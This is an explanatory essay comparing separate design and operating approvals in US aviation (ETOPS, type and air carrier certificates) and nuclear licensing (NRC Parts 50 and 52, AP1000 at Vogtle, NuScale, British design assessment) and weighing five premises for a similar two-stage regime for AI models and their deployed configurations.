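# Separate approval of design and operation: aviation and nuclear regulation as a model for AI

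## Approving a design and approving its use

Separate approval of design and operation is a way of regulating machines that can do great harm. To approve a design, a regulator examines it and states the conditions under which it is safe. To approve its operation, the regulator examines an organisation that wants to use the machine and permits it to use the approved design in stated ways. Civil aviation works like this, with type certificates for aircraft designs and operating certificates for airlines, and US nuclear law lets a regulator certify a standard reactor design apart from any site or owner. AI regulation could in principle work the same way, with a regulator certifying a limit on what an AI model can do and then licensing each way of using the model.

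### One aircraft, two approvals

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes both judgments. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026), a public outline of aircraft certification, describes how designs are approved. The agency decides which rules the new aircraft must meet, agrees with the manufacturer on the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations that will show it meets them, and then has the aircraft inspected and flown. This process does not depend on which airline will buy the aircraft, and it ends with a type certificate that approves the design and all its component parts.

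An airline faces a different examination. The statute behind the FAA's *Introduction to Certification* requires the agency to find that the company is properly equipped and able to operate safely. Before issuing a certificate, inspectors look at how the company writes its procedures and how it finds and manages hazards in its operations, and they watch it fly proving tests. The process is also meant to screen out applicants who are unwilling to follow the rules, a fault that testing an aircraft would not reveal.

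For twin-engined airliners on long ocean routes, US regulators judge the design and its use separately. If one engine fails, the aircraft has to reach an airport using the other. Since 1953 US rules have therefore kept twins within 60 minutes' flying time of an adequate airport, measured at single-engine speed in still air, unless the FAA allows more. Permission to fly further is called ETOPS, for extended operations. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), its guidance to airlines, traces the practice to 1985 and describes it as a "two-step approval", with one step for the combination of airframe and engine and another for the airline's operation.

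The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, an appendix to the airworthiness rules, sets the technical standard for approving a design. A manufacturer that wants approval for diversion times of more than 180 minutes can rely on the aircraft's service record. The world fleet must normally have run for at least 250,000 engine-hours, with no more than one in-flight shutdown per 100,000 engine-hours. A flight test must also show that a crew can divert safely with an engine out and the worst system failures likely in service. A newer aircraft can qualify through more testing instead of a service record. The flight manual must then give the maximum diversion time, followed by the sentence "This finding does not constitute operational approval to conduct ETOPS."

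In December 2011 Boeing (2011) announced that the FAA had approved the design of its 777s with General Electric engines for diversions of up to 330 minutes. The company expected approval of the Rolls-Royce version within months. Air New Zealand, which flew 777-200ERs with Rolls-Royce engines, needed its own approval to use the new limit. According to Avionics Today's *First Flight Approved for 330 ETOPS* (2015), the airline began flying these aircraft under a 240-minute approval in October 2014, flew long routes under that limit for about a year, and received its 330-minute approval in November 2015. It had to satisfy New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority as well as the FAA's requirements. AINonline's *Air New Zealand 777 Makes First 330-Minute ETOPS Flight* (2015) dates the first flight under the new limit to 1 December, from Auckland to Buenos Aires, about 12 hours non-stop.

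To get the operating approval, an airline has to show that it has stricter engine maintenance than usual, pilots who know the diversion airports and the weather there, a working link to its dispatch office, and fuel planning that allows for the loss of an engine or of cabin pressure. Another airline with an identical 777 would have to show all this for its own operation. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, divides the burden of proof the same way in its training material. The manufacturer first demonstrates compliance for the design approval, and the airline then demonstrates it for the operating approval.

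That order has exceptions. US rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, let an airline operate a twin-engine aircraft that has no ETOPS design approval on certain Caribbean and western Atlantic routes, with diversions of up to 75 minutes, if the FAA has reviewed the aircraft's record and found nothing that would prevent safe operation. So even in aviation, the amount of design scrutiny varies with the use.

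### A model and what surrounds it

The closest equivalent in AI to an aircraft design is the model. A model is a trained network that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output. It consists of a very large set of numbers determined by training. Suppose a company has trained a language model, M, that is good at writing software.

On its own, M can only return text. To do more, it needs a scaffold (also called a harness), the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. If M's output contains a command to open a file, the scaffold opens the file, adds the contents to M's next input and runs M again. This loop continues until the task is finished or someone stops it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes the current generation of AI agents as general-purpose models with scaffolding added for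 reasoning, memory and tool use. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also describes an agent as a whole software system, which contains one or more models and acts within some environment.

A deployed configuration consists of a model and its scaffold, tools, permissions, safeguards, human oversight and setting of use. M can be part of any number of configurations. Three examples follow.

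| Configuration | What surrounds M | What it can change by itself | Where a human comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, a chat assistant | A chat window, no tools | Nothing outside the conversation | The user reads each answer and decides what to do with it |
| B, a coding agent | A scaffold that can read and edit the files of one repository, the store of a project's code | A proposed version of the code | A developer must approve each merge, the step that puts changes into the main version |
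| C, an unattended coding agent | The same scaffold, with network access, running overnight | The main version of the code, and whatever it can reach over the network | Nobody approves anything; staff can read the logs and switch it off |

The numbers that make up M are identical in all three. An owner can turn B into C without any retraining, by opening a network connection, removing the approval step and letting the agent run through the night.

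Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without human involvement. Feng and colleagues distinguish it from ability: a very able agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before every action. They hold an example agent's model, tools and environment fixed and vary only the user's role, from operator (the user directs the work and the agent helps on request) through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. B is close to their approver level, where the agent works alone and stops only for obstacles or for consequential steps that need approval. C is close to the observer level, where the user can only watch the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. A hardly fits the scale, since it takes no actions for anyone to supervise.

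Feng and colleagues' definition differs in a way that matters to a regulator, because a "user" may be another AI agent. If a second AI system took over the developer's job of approving merges in B, the agent would still have an approver under their definition, but no human would be involved.

Autonomy is also distinct from reach. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs unsupervised in the background all day but can call only a calculator, so it has high autonomy and very little power to affect anything. The change from B to C raises both, because the network connection extends what the agent can affect and dropping the approval step removes the person who might have objected. That person may have given little protection, though. Feng and colleagues ask how to keep approval from becoming a rubber stamp, and they point out that an agent that needs only one easy click to produce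 a risky result is about as risky as one that needs no click.

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing time or further training. Suppose an evaluator asks M, in a plain chat window, to find a security flaw in a large program, and M fails. M might succeed with a debugger, a hundred attempts, better instructions or extra training on similar problems. The failure alone therefore does not show whether M lacks the ability or the evaluator did too little to elicit it.

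### Five premises for two-stage AI rules

In outline, a two-stage rule would require a regulator to examine M before release and issue a certificate that sets a ceiling on its abilities and limits on its use. A software company that wanted to run B would then apply for a licence for B. If it later wanted C, it would apply again, and the regulator would look at the network access, the missing approval step and the company itself without re-examining M. The case for such a rule depends on five premises, all of which must hold.

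1. *Testing a model once can bound what it can do.* "Once" means that the regulator need not start again for each new use of M. "Bound" asks for more than a list of test results. The regulator wants a capability ceiling: the most M can do under any configuration in a stated class, including configurations that nobody has built yet. Each success in a test shows that M can do at least that much, so tests approach the ceiling from below, and the quality of the elicitation determines how close they get. If the premise holds, a regulator could certify, say, that M cannot break into a well-defended computer network with any scaffold of a described kind, and whoever reviewed B or C could rely on that finding.

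2. *Risk in use depends on the configuration.* The profile of an agent built on one underlying model "may vary hugely", in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's words, with its environment and the tools attached to it. They contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars. With M, a single programming mistake is a bad suggestion in A, a change that a reviewer may reject in B, and a fault in the main code by morning in C. The premise leaves room for the model to matter too, and the two-stage scheme depends on that. If the configuration settled everything, there would be no point in certifying M. If it settled nothing, one approval of M would serve for A, B and C alike.

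3. *An identifiable operator controls the configuration.* The operator, in the regulatory sense, is the party that controls how a machine or system is used and answers to the regulator for that use. (Feng and colleagues use the word differently, for a user who directs an agent's work step by step.) Air New Zealand is the operator of its 777s: it picks the routes, trains the crews, looks after the engines and holds the approval. The premise means that C has a counterpart to Air New Zealand. Several parties have a hand in C, among them the company that trained M, the author of the scaffold, the firm whose computers run it and the business whose code it edits. A regulator must be able to name one that can take away the network connection, restore the approval step and stop the run, and must be able to hold that party to account.

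4. *Configurations can be reviewed in the numbers and at the speed at which they arise.* Aviation supplies a sense of scale. In 2011 Boeing counted 53 operators of the 777 and a little over 120 airlines flying its twins on extended routes, and Air New Zealand spent about a year at one limit before it moved to the next. A developer can make C out of B in an afternoon. Feng and colleagues' own proposal gives some idea of the work involved. They suggest "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body tests an agent and states the highest level of autonomy at which it may run, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A new database tool, or a move from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then go through the procedure again, though perhaps a faster version of it if the change is small. The premise does not demand that an official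 read every file. Review could also take the form of a general licence, which is permission granted by rule to everyone who meets stated conditions. Whatever the form, it has to keep up.

5. *Limits set at the first stage can bind the second.* The first stage is the approval of M, and the second is the licensing of A, B or C. In aviation a link of this kind exists on paper and in practice. The 777's design approval came with a maximum diversion time and with a document of required equipment, maintenance and procedures, and an airline's permission for long ocean flights presupposes both. Such a binding condition is an operating limitation. It keeps use inside the certified envelope, the full range of conditions in which the manufacturer has shown the design to be safe. A certificate for M might likewise forbid network access unless a human approves each consequential action. For that limit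 to bind, the licensing authority must have to refuse C as it stands, and the operator must be unable, or at least very unlikely, to switch the approval step off once it holds a licence for something safer.

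## How aircraft and airlines are approved

A US airline that flies a new type of airliner depends on four kinds of FAA certificate. Three concern the aircraft. One covers the design, another covers the factory, and each aircraft built there gets its own. The fourth is issued to the airline, along with operations specifications that list what the airline may do and where.

### From a design to an aircraft in service

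The type certificate comes first, and the manufacturer holds it. For a large airliner, the manufacturer must show that the design meets Part 25 of the federal aviation rules, the airworthiness standards for that class. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires the manufacturer to show, before the official flight tests, that the aircraft meets the structural requirements, has completed its ground inspections and tests, and matches the design submitted. It also requires one part of the flight testing to last at least 300 hours if the turbine engines are of a type new to certified aircraft, and at least 150 hours otherwise. The FAA also issues a data sheet that records the main specifications and limits of the approved design.

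The rules for airlines rely on this approval. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart H—Aircraft Requirements* bars an airline from operating any airplane whose maker applied for a type certificate after 29 March 1995, unless the airplane was approved under Part 25. A manufacturer therefore cannot get a design approved under a lighter standard and then sell the airplane for airline service.

The FAA often issues the production certificate together with the type certificate. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as permission to build aircraft to the approved design. To get it, a manufacturer must show that it has a quality system to ensure each aircraft matches that design. The manufacturer must then make every finished aircraft available for inspection, and the FAA issues an airworthiness certificate if the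 aircraft conforms to the design and is in a condition for safe operation. These two steps would involve less work for AI because copies of a model's weights are identical, but someone would still have to check that the copy in use was the certified one.

The aircraft certificates and the airline's certificate normally have no expiry date. The aviation statute lets the FAA amend, suspend or revoke any of them if safety requires it, and the holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board. The airworthiness certificate is the easiest to lose, since it stays valid only while the owner keeps up the required maintenance and the registration. An airline also may not fly an aircraft that has fallen into disrepair, even if nobody has withdrawn the aircraft's certificate.

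### From a company to an airline

Part 119 of the FAA's rules sets out who needs an air carrier certificate, and Part 121 governs how large airlines operate. The certificate establishes that the company is fit to run an airline, and the operations specifications list what it is permitted to do. The FAA can add or remove a single permission, such as flying ocean routes farther from a diversion airport, by amending the specifications without changing the certificate.

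The certificate also determines who is responsible for the aircraft once it is in service. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart L—Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations* makes the airline primarily responsible for the airworthiness of its fleet. The airline may hire another company to maintain its engines, but it remains responsible, and the contractor must follow the airline's maintenance manual. The regulator can therefore hold one party to account even though many firms work on an airliner. Under the third premise, configuration C, the unattended coding agent, would also need one accountable party.

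International rules also treat aircraft and their operation separately. Annex 8 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, covers the airworthiness of aircraft, and Annex 6 covers their operation. Different countries can therefore be responsible for different approvals. For an Air New Zealand 777, the United States approves the design, while New Zealand registers the aircraft, issues its airworthiness certificate and certifies the airline. US rules also let a US airline lease a foreign-registered aircraft without crew and fly it under the foreign airworthiness certificate, if the design has a US type certificate and the aircraft meets US requirements.

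Before passengers board, an airline has to make proving flights. US rules set two minimums:

- An aircraft type that nobody has yet proven in a given kind of operation needs at least 100 hours of proving tests on top of its certification tests. The FAA can shorten the 100 hours for a proficient applicant, but at least 10 hours must take place at night, and it cannot waive those.
- Each airline must fly at least 50 hours with each type of aircraft for each kind of operation it plans, unless the FAA authorises otherwise. The same 50 hours apply again if someone materially alters the design, for example by fitting a different type of engine.

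In both cases the flights must include a representative number of landings at airports along the way. The airline may carry mail and cargo with approval, but it may not carry passengers.

The two minimums serve different purposes. In an amendment to the rule, the FAA explained that the flights mainly demonstrate reliability when the aircraft is new. When the aircraft has a long service record but the airline has never flown it, they demonstrate "competence to handle the aircraft". The tenth airline to buy a 777 therefore still has to make these flights, even though the aircraft's reliability is already established. In an equivalent system for AI, a business that planned to run configuration B or C would first try it in its own setting, with nothing important at stake, after the regulator had finished testing M.

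### Extended operations as a certified ceiling

ETOPS adds a further layer to both approvals. For the design, the FAA looks at the aircraft's systems and at its engines.

The aircraft needs at least three independent sources of electrical power, and its cargo fire suppression system must keep working for the longest diversion plus 15 minutes, in case the crew has to wait or make a second approach. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), which turned two decades of guidance into regulation, also describes a test of the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that can supply electricity. If the aircraft relies on this unit, the unit must be able to start after several hours in the cold at high altitude.

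The engines have to fail rarely. Regulators measure this by the number of in-flight shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, averaged over the previous 12 months. They apply the measure to the world fleet of each combination of airframe and engine, and separately to each airline.

| Maximum diversion time | World-fleet rate for design approval | Airline's own rate that triggers a review | Experience an airline normally needs |
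|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05, with fixes listed that would bring it to 0.02 | Above 0.05 | 12 months with the aircraft and engine |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | Above 0.03 | 12 months of 120-minute operations |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | Above 0.02 | An existing 180-minute approval; beyond 240 minutes, two years at 180 or more, including one at 240 |

The permitted rate of engine shutdowns falls as the diversion gets longer because the remaining engine has to run for longer. If one engine has stopped, and the rate is 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance that the other stops during a three-hour diversion is about 3 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 6 in 100,000. For the 777's 330 minutes, or five and a half hours, at a rate of 0.01, the chance is about 5.5 in 100,000, so halving the rate roughly makes up for the extra time.

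This is only a rough illustration, and it assumes that the engines fail independently. That assumption breaks down if a mechanic makes the same mistake on both. Under US rules, airlines therefore may not work on both engines, or on any other matching pair of critical systems, during one maintenance visit unless this is unavoidable. In that case, either a different technician must do each job or a second qualified person must supervise directly, and a test must follow.

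An aircraft that has not yet entered service has no shutdown rate, so for the 777 in 1994 the FAA issued special conditions that allowed approval for 180 minutes at the same time as the basic type certificate (FAA, 2003). The current version of this route, called "Early ETOPS", requires the manufacturer to review the relevant problems of its earlier aircraft and show what it has done to prevent each one. The manufacturer must also test the engine installation and then take it apart, run any auxiliary power unit the approval depends on through 3,000 simulated flights, and fly full-length diversions with an engine out. Once the aircraft is in service, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the manufacturer of a twin to track and resolve problems for the first 250,000 engine-hours, and for longer if the shutdown rate has not settled below the limit. Early ETOPS is the closest that ETOPS comes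 to the first premise, under which a regulator must bound what a machine will do before anyone uses it.

An airline then gains its own approval in steps. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix P to Part 121—Requirements for ETOPS and Polar Operations* lists the steps, from 75 minutes to more than 240, with the design approval that each requires. Air New Zealand's year at 240 minutes before it moved to 330 matches the last step. The FAA can accept other evidence of competence in place of the required months of service, and by 2008 it had granted most of its recent ETOPS approvals that way. Every applicant still has to fly at least one validation flight.

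Most approvals for twin-engine aircraft beyond 180 minutes of diversion time apply only in named regions, and those beyond 240 minutes apply only between specified pairs of cities. Airlines must plan to stay within 180 minutes wherever they can, and must tell the crew each time why a flight will go further. The FAA limits the regions partly to keep airlines from using more diversion time than they need, since a longer diversion may carry more risk. Conditions on a route can also change while the aircraft stays the same. The 2007 rule notes that the US military had given up long-standing diversion airports in the Aleutians and the Pacific, including Adak and Wake Island, while traffic over remote regions was growing. This supports the second premise, that risk depends on the circumstances of use as well as on the machine.

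The FAA keeps monitoring the world fleet after it approves a design. Airframe and engine makers normally send it monthly reports, which include the airlines flying the airframe-engine combination and the diversion time each airline is allowed. The makers must also send operators the service information needed to keep the shutdown rate within the limit. If the rate exceeds the limit, the FAA asks the makers what they are doing about it. If it finds an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order that may require repairs or withdraw the ETOPS approval. It can also order several repairs at once when no single cause is dangerous but the causes together produce too many shutdowns.

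An airline whose shutdown rate exceeds the limit does not automatically lose its permission. It must review its whole operation for common causes and systematic errors, and report its findings and corrections to the FAA within 30 days. It must also report each shutdown within 96 hours. A review makes more sense than a penalty because the rate for a small fleet means little. An airline whose engines ran for 40,000 hours in a year would reach a rate of 0.025 with a single shutdown, above the limit for the longest routes.

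ETOPS is the closest existing case of a certified ceiling with separate permissions beneath it. The configuration, maintenance and procedures document applies the conditions of the design approval to the airline, and US rules forbid ETOPS flights beyond 75 minutes with a twin that does not comply with it. The FAA raised the ceiling as evidence accumulated, from 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977 to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988. By 2004 airlines were making more than 1,000 ETOPS flights a day with twins, up from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985, and the engine shutdown rate was less than half its 1980s level.

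The FAA sometimes lets airlines exceed a design's approved diversion time by up to 15 per cent, but only if time-limited systems such as fire suppression last long enough. An airline with a 120-minute approval can get permission to plan particular flights at up to 138 minutes with a design approved for only 120, as long as those systems last at least 138. In the North Pacific, twin-engine aircraft with a 180-minute design approval may go to 207 minutes when volcanic activity, weather or a similar problem closes the nearer airports. Their limiting systems must then last 222 minutes, which is the longer diversion plus the usual 15 minutes.

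A larger difference is that a diversion limit records only how far from an airport the manufacturer has shown the aircraft can safely fly. A 777 is physically able to fly more than 330 minutes from the nearest airport, beyond its limit. The capability ceiling that a regulator would want for M would be a finding that M *cannot* do certain things, whoever is using it. Engine shutdowns can also be counted, and the record of them grows with every hour flown, whereas an ability that nobody has elicited does not appear in any record. ETOPS therefore supports the fifth premise, that limits on a design can bind its users, much more strongly than it supports the first.

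### How long certification takes

Approving a new aircraft design takes years, and it takes longest for designs that fit none of the existing standards, such as electric aircraft that take off vertically. At a House hearing in December 2025, the chair of the aviation subcommittee, Troy Nehls, complained that nobody yet had a type certificate for one.

For such aircraft, the FAA has to set the standards before it can test against them. It can borrow requirements from several parts of its rules, and it records the negotiation in documents called issue papers. The first identifies the standards the aircraft must meet, and a later one covers whether it meets them. Inman and colleagues, lawyers who advise the industry, say the first is the slow part because the designer and the agency go back and forth over proposed criteria and the designer submits large amounts of data to support them.

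A regulator that set out to certify M would begin in the same position, and the FAA's existing methods for software would be of limited help. Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* that the agency already had the legal powers to regulate AI on board aircraft but would have to change its methods. Its software checks are hard to apply to AI because they depend on repeatable and deterministic results, on tracing the system's behaviour back to stated requirements, and on repeatable tests across the typical range of inputs.

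The Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act, introduced in 2026 as S. 3885 in the Senate and H.R. 7553 in the House, aims to speed up approval for the new aircraft. It would give the FAA 180 days to publish a plan for improving the issue-paper process, including a stable policy on recurring subjects. Within 270 days the agency would have to set expected time ranges for the main steps, including its own replies to applicants. It would also have to publish guidance on which findings it can delegate to outside representatives, separating routine findings from safety-critical ones. Corrigan and colleagues note that watchdogs have warned for years about poor supervision of the FAA's outside certifiers.

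The Senate commerce committee approved an amended version of the bill on 22 July 2026, with three recorded votes against. The amendments made the new timelines explicitly non-binding. In early August the bill was waiting for the full Senate, and its House companion was still in committee.

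## How reactor designs and power plants are licensed

Lawyers call the older way of licensing a US reactor "two-step" and the newer way "one-step", as in the law firm Orrick's briefing *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). These labels are confusing because only the newer way can separate the approval of a design from the approval of its use.

The older licensing process follows Part 50 of the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. An electricity company first applies for a permit to build one plant on one site. When the plant is nearly finished, the same company applies for a licence to operate it.

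Under Part 52, a designer can ask the NRC to certify a standard reactor design before anyone has chosen a site or agreed to buy a reactor. An electricity company then applies for a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation, and its application can refer to the certified design instead of justifying it again. Morgan Lewis' *NRC More than Doubles Duration of Reactor Design Certifications* (2025) explains that the certificate alone does not authorise anyone to build or run a plant.

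An AI rule modelled on Part 50 would require a company to get permission to train model M and, later, to run it. A second company that wanted to use M would gain nothing from that review. Part 52 is much closer to the two-stage rule for AI.

The combined licence covers what the design certificate leaves open. eCFR's *Combined Licenses*, the online text of the federal rules, lists what an applicant must describe, including the site's earthquake history, the nearby population, emergency plans, staff qualifications and operator training. The NRC must find that the company is technically and financially qualified. The applicant must also assume a large release of radioactive material from the reactor core and show that a person at the edge of the plant's exclusion area would receive no more than 25 rem in any two-hour period. That calculation depends on the site, so a reactor could pass at some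 sites but not others. This further supports the second premise, that risk depends on the configuration.

### Moving the uncertainty to the start

Under Part 50, a company could start building while major safety questions were still open. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1961, ruling that the regulator could postpone its final safety findings until construction was complete. Once the plant was built and most of the money spent, the company faced a second round of hearings, where opponents could challenge the design itself.

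The NRC created Part 52 in April 1989 to encourage standard designs, mainly because it expected them to be safer. Its second aim was to settle safety and environmental questions before construction. Part 52 also let companies get a site approved in advance, for 10 to 20 years, so that a buyer could combine an approved site with an approved design.

The proposed rule drew more than 70 sets of comments, and the sharpest disagreement was over what opponents could still contest once a plant was built. An industry council said nobody would seriously consider ordering a plant if significant new information could reopen the design after construction. The Union of Concerned Scientists replied that a licensing proceeding without uncertainty is a sham. A citizens' group from Ohio went further and said that in a perfectly fair proceeding each side would have a 50 per cent chance of winning.

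The NRC replied to the Ohio group that if opponents could contest a design issue twice, with an even chance of winning each time, they would have a 75 per cent chance (1 − ½ × ½) of stopping the plant. Its main answer was that Part 52 does not remove uncertainty but "simply reallocates it to the beginning of the licensing process." A hearing after construction would consider only whether the company had built what the licence described. Anyone who thought the licence itself was inadequate would have to petition the agency separately.

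Another group objected that the second step had exposed many faults in existing reactors. The NRC replied that these faults were found because someone had to resolve the design issues and make the construction match the design before the plant could run, not because licensing had two steps. Part 52 still required both. This reply is good if engineers can find a design's faults from documents, analysis and tests. It would be weaker for M, because evaluators may discover an ability only after many people have used the model. An AI regulator that copied Part 52 would rely heavily on the first premise, that testing a model once can establish the limits of what it can do.

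### What a certified design must include

The NRC also had to decide how much of a plant's design a designer must submit. Engineers call the reactor and its closely connected systems the nuclear island, to distinguish them from the rest of the plant, such as the turbines. Some in the industry wanted certificates for partial designs. The NRC refused for designs similar to existing reactors, because long experience had shown that problems in the rest of the plant could harm the nuclear island. Designers of these reactors must submit a design for the whole plant except its site-specific elements.

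The 1989 rule made an exception for advanced designs. A designer could submit only part of a plant after using a full-scale prototype to show that the rest could not significantly affect safe operation.

M without its scaffold resembles a partial design, since C's tools and network connection are outside M. Under the NRC's standard, a regulator would have to either certify M together with a scaffold or demand proof that no permitted scaffold could make M unsafe. The second option is again the capability ceiling, a kind of claim the NRC would have accepted only after a full-scale test.

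The amount of testing also depended on how new the design was. For otherwise conventional reactors that rely on natural forces such as gravity for cooling, the agency expected a mixture of operating experience, tests and analysis. It expected to require a prototype for reactors that do not use ordinary water as a coolant. The agency thought analysis alone was very unlikely to be enough for any advanced design.

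The NRC certifies a design by issuing a regulation, so the designer does not hold a licence for it. Commenters on both sides would have preferred a licence, some because its holder has clearer rights and others because they thought it would guarantee a formal, trial-like hearing. The agency preferred a regulation because a design certificate applies generally, as regulations do. Certifying by regulation also allowed foreign companies to submit designs.

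### Finality and the owner's freedom to make changes

Once the NRC has certified a design, it must treat the questions it settled as resolved when it licenses a plant that uses the design. This rule, called finality, makes a certificate valuable to a buyer, but it also restricts the regulator. In 1989 the NRC could change a certificate only to bring the design into line with the rules in force when it was certified, or to ensure adequate protection of the public.

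The list has since grown, and eCFR's *Finality of standard design certifications* now gives seven grounds for changing a certified design. They include correcting material errors, reducing unnecessary regulatory burden without reducing protection, and making a substantial safety improvement that justifies its cost. The NRC must make any such change through a new rule, with public comment, and must normally apply it to every plant that uses the design. For plants licensed without a certified design, a separate policy, the backfit rule, limits new requirements.

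Owners have more freedom than the regulator. The certificate for the AP1000, a large water-cooled reactor designed by Westinghouse, shows how this works. In the text that FindLaw reproduces, the design information falls into two main tiers:

- **Tier 1** contains the principal design descriptions and the assumptions about the site. An owner needs an exemption to depart from it, and the NRC must refuse if the change would significantly reduce safety.
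- **Tier 2** contains the supporting detail. An owner may depart from most of it without asking, but must first check the change against a list of tests.

The owner needs a licence amendment if, for example, the change would raise the frequency of an already analysed accident by more than a minimal amount, or make a new type of accident possible. Changes to some Tier 2 items marked with an asterisk, such as the type of coolant pump, need approval whatever their effect. Changes to other marked items need it only until the plant first reaches full power. The owner must keep records of all departures until the licence ends, and the NRC can audit them.

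A rule like this would help with the fourth premise, that review can keep up with the number of configurations. The developer of B, the supervised coding agent, could reword an instruction without approval but would need approval to remove the human who approves merges. For changes between those two, the developer would have to judge whether the change made a new kind of accident possible. A reactor owner can make that judgment because the design documents describe the accidents that engineers have analysed. Someone would have to write an equivalent list for B, and its quality would be limited by the testing used to produce it.

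### From the AP1000 certificate to Vogtle

Southern Nuclear used the AP1000 design for Units 3 and 4 of its Vogtle plant in Georgia. Unit 3 was the first reactor that the NRC authorised to start up under a combined licence.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2002 | Westinghouse applies for certification of the AP1000 |
| January 2006 | The NRC publishes the certification rule |
| December 2011 | The NRC certifies an amended design |
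| February 2012 | The NRC issues combined licences for Vogtle 3 and 4 |
| July 2022 | Southern Nuclear completes the required checks on Unit 3 |
| August 2022 | The NRC allows Unit 3 to load fuel and operate |
| July 2023 | Unit 3 enters commercial operation |
| April 2024 | Unit 4 enters commercial operation |

The AP1000's first certification took nearly four years, by the dates in NRC (2006), and Westinghouse later amended the design. The agency made the amended rule effective at once by notifying Southern Nuclear directly, as NRC (2011) records, and it issued the combined licences about six weeks later. The first US buyer to finish an AP1000 therefore had a licence that depended on a version of the design the NRC had only just approved.

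The checks completed in July 2022 are called ITAAC (inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria). Each pairs a task, such as testing a piece of equipment, with the result the owner must obtain. Many come from the certified design, and others cover matters such as emergency planning. When the NRC issues a combined licence, the rule requires it to choose a set that is "necessary and sufficient" to give reasonable assurance that the owner has built the plant as licensed and will operate it that way.

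The owner may build before the NRC has accepted any of the results, but it does so at its own risk. It notifies the agency as it completes each item, and again if it later learns something that undermines a result. eCFR sets out a timetable for the last months before the owner loads fuel:

1. At least 270 days ahead, the owner tells the NRC when it plans to load fuel.
2. By 225 days ahead, it explains how it will complete any remaining ITAAC.
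3. At least 180 days ahead, the NRC announces the planned operation. People whom it may affect then have 60 days to ask for a hearing on whether the plant meets the criteria.
4. The owner may not operate the plant until the NRC finds that it has met all the criteria.

A person who asks for a hearing must show that the plant fails or will fail a criterion, and that the failure matters for safety. The NRC can grant the hearing and still let the plant run in the meantime if it is satisfied that the public will be safe.

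Vogtle 3 had 398 ITAAC, according to Southern Company's *Historic Nuclear Regulatory Commission 103(g) finding marks a critical step* (2022). The company completed them on 29 July 2022, and the NRC made its finding on 3 August. The NRC could act quickly because it had reviewed the results as they came in. It based the finding mainly on the owner's notifications and its staff's inspections (NRC, 2022). The staff had also inspected the company's operating programmes. A memo sent to the commissioners two days before the finding, the NRC's *Finding in Accordance with 10 CFR 52.103(g)* (2022), reports that all the programmes required for fuel loading were in place or on track.

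Vogtle shows that a project can run late and over budget even when its design is settled early. Early plans had the two units costing about $14 billion and starting operation in 2016 and 2017. They ended up costing more than $30 billion, and both were about seven years late. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in 2017 while it was still responsible for construction. The NRC made its finding for Unit 3 five days after the last ITAAC was complete, so the late-stage hearings that had worried the industry in 1989 did not delay the unit.

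An AI regulator could copy ITAAC fairly easily. Before allowing B to run, it could require the operator to show that the agent cannot reach the network and that the approval step blocks an unapproved merge. But ITAAC generally expire once the NRC has made its finding, and other rules then keep the plant within its approved design, including technical specifications that limit how the owner may run it. Rebuilding a reactor is also slow and hard to hide, while B can become C in an afternoon, so a test passed before launch would be weak evidence of the agent's state a month later. The fifth premise, that first-stage limits can bind the second stage, would need checks that continue after launch.

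### NuScale's second approval

NuScale Power, an American company, designs small reactors, called modules, that an owner can install in groups. At the end of 2016, it applied for certification of a design with up to twelve modules, each producing about 50 megawatts of electricity. The NRC's staff finished their technical review in August 2020, and the certification rule took effect in February 2023, more than six years after the application.

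By then NuScale wanted to sell a module that produced 77 megawatts. The certificate did not cover the extra power, so the company submitted a new application for a plant with six of these modules. The NRC approved the design in May 2025, this time through a standard design approval, which the agency's staff issue without making a regulation. This is quicker but gives a buyer less protection, because it does not bind the commissioners when they decide on a licence.

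A largely familiar reactor therefore needed another review because its power had increased by more than half. A similar AI rule would require M's developer to apply again if new training made M much more capable. The harder case for AI is that a user could draw a new ability out of M without its developer having changed anything, whereas NuScale chose to raise the power and knew by how much.

### Design assessment and site licences in Britain

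Britain also assesses a reactor's design separately from the organisation that will run it, but its design approval has less legal force. In the voluntary Generic Design Assessment, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) examines the design's safety and security, and the environmental regulators examine its effects on the environment. If the design passes, ONR issues a Design Acceptance Confirmation, normally valid for ten years, and the Environment Agency issues a parallel statement.

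A company needs a nuclear site licence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 to install and operate the reactor. ONR examines whether the company has the staff, organisation and control over the site to manage the risks. ONR can use the licence's standard conditions to stop the company from passing important stages of construction and commissioning without permission. The company must understand and take responsibility for the reactor's safety case, even though another firm designed the reactor.

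The two approvals can come in either order. ONR granted the site licence for Hinkley Point C, a plant in south-west England, in November 2012 and accepted its reactor design in December. Approval in one country does not carry over to another. ONR accepted the AP1000 only in March 2017, more than eleven years after the first US certificate, and no company has built one in Britain.

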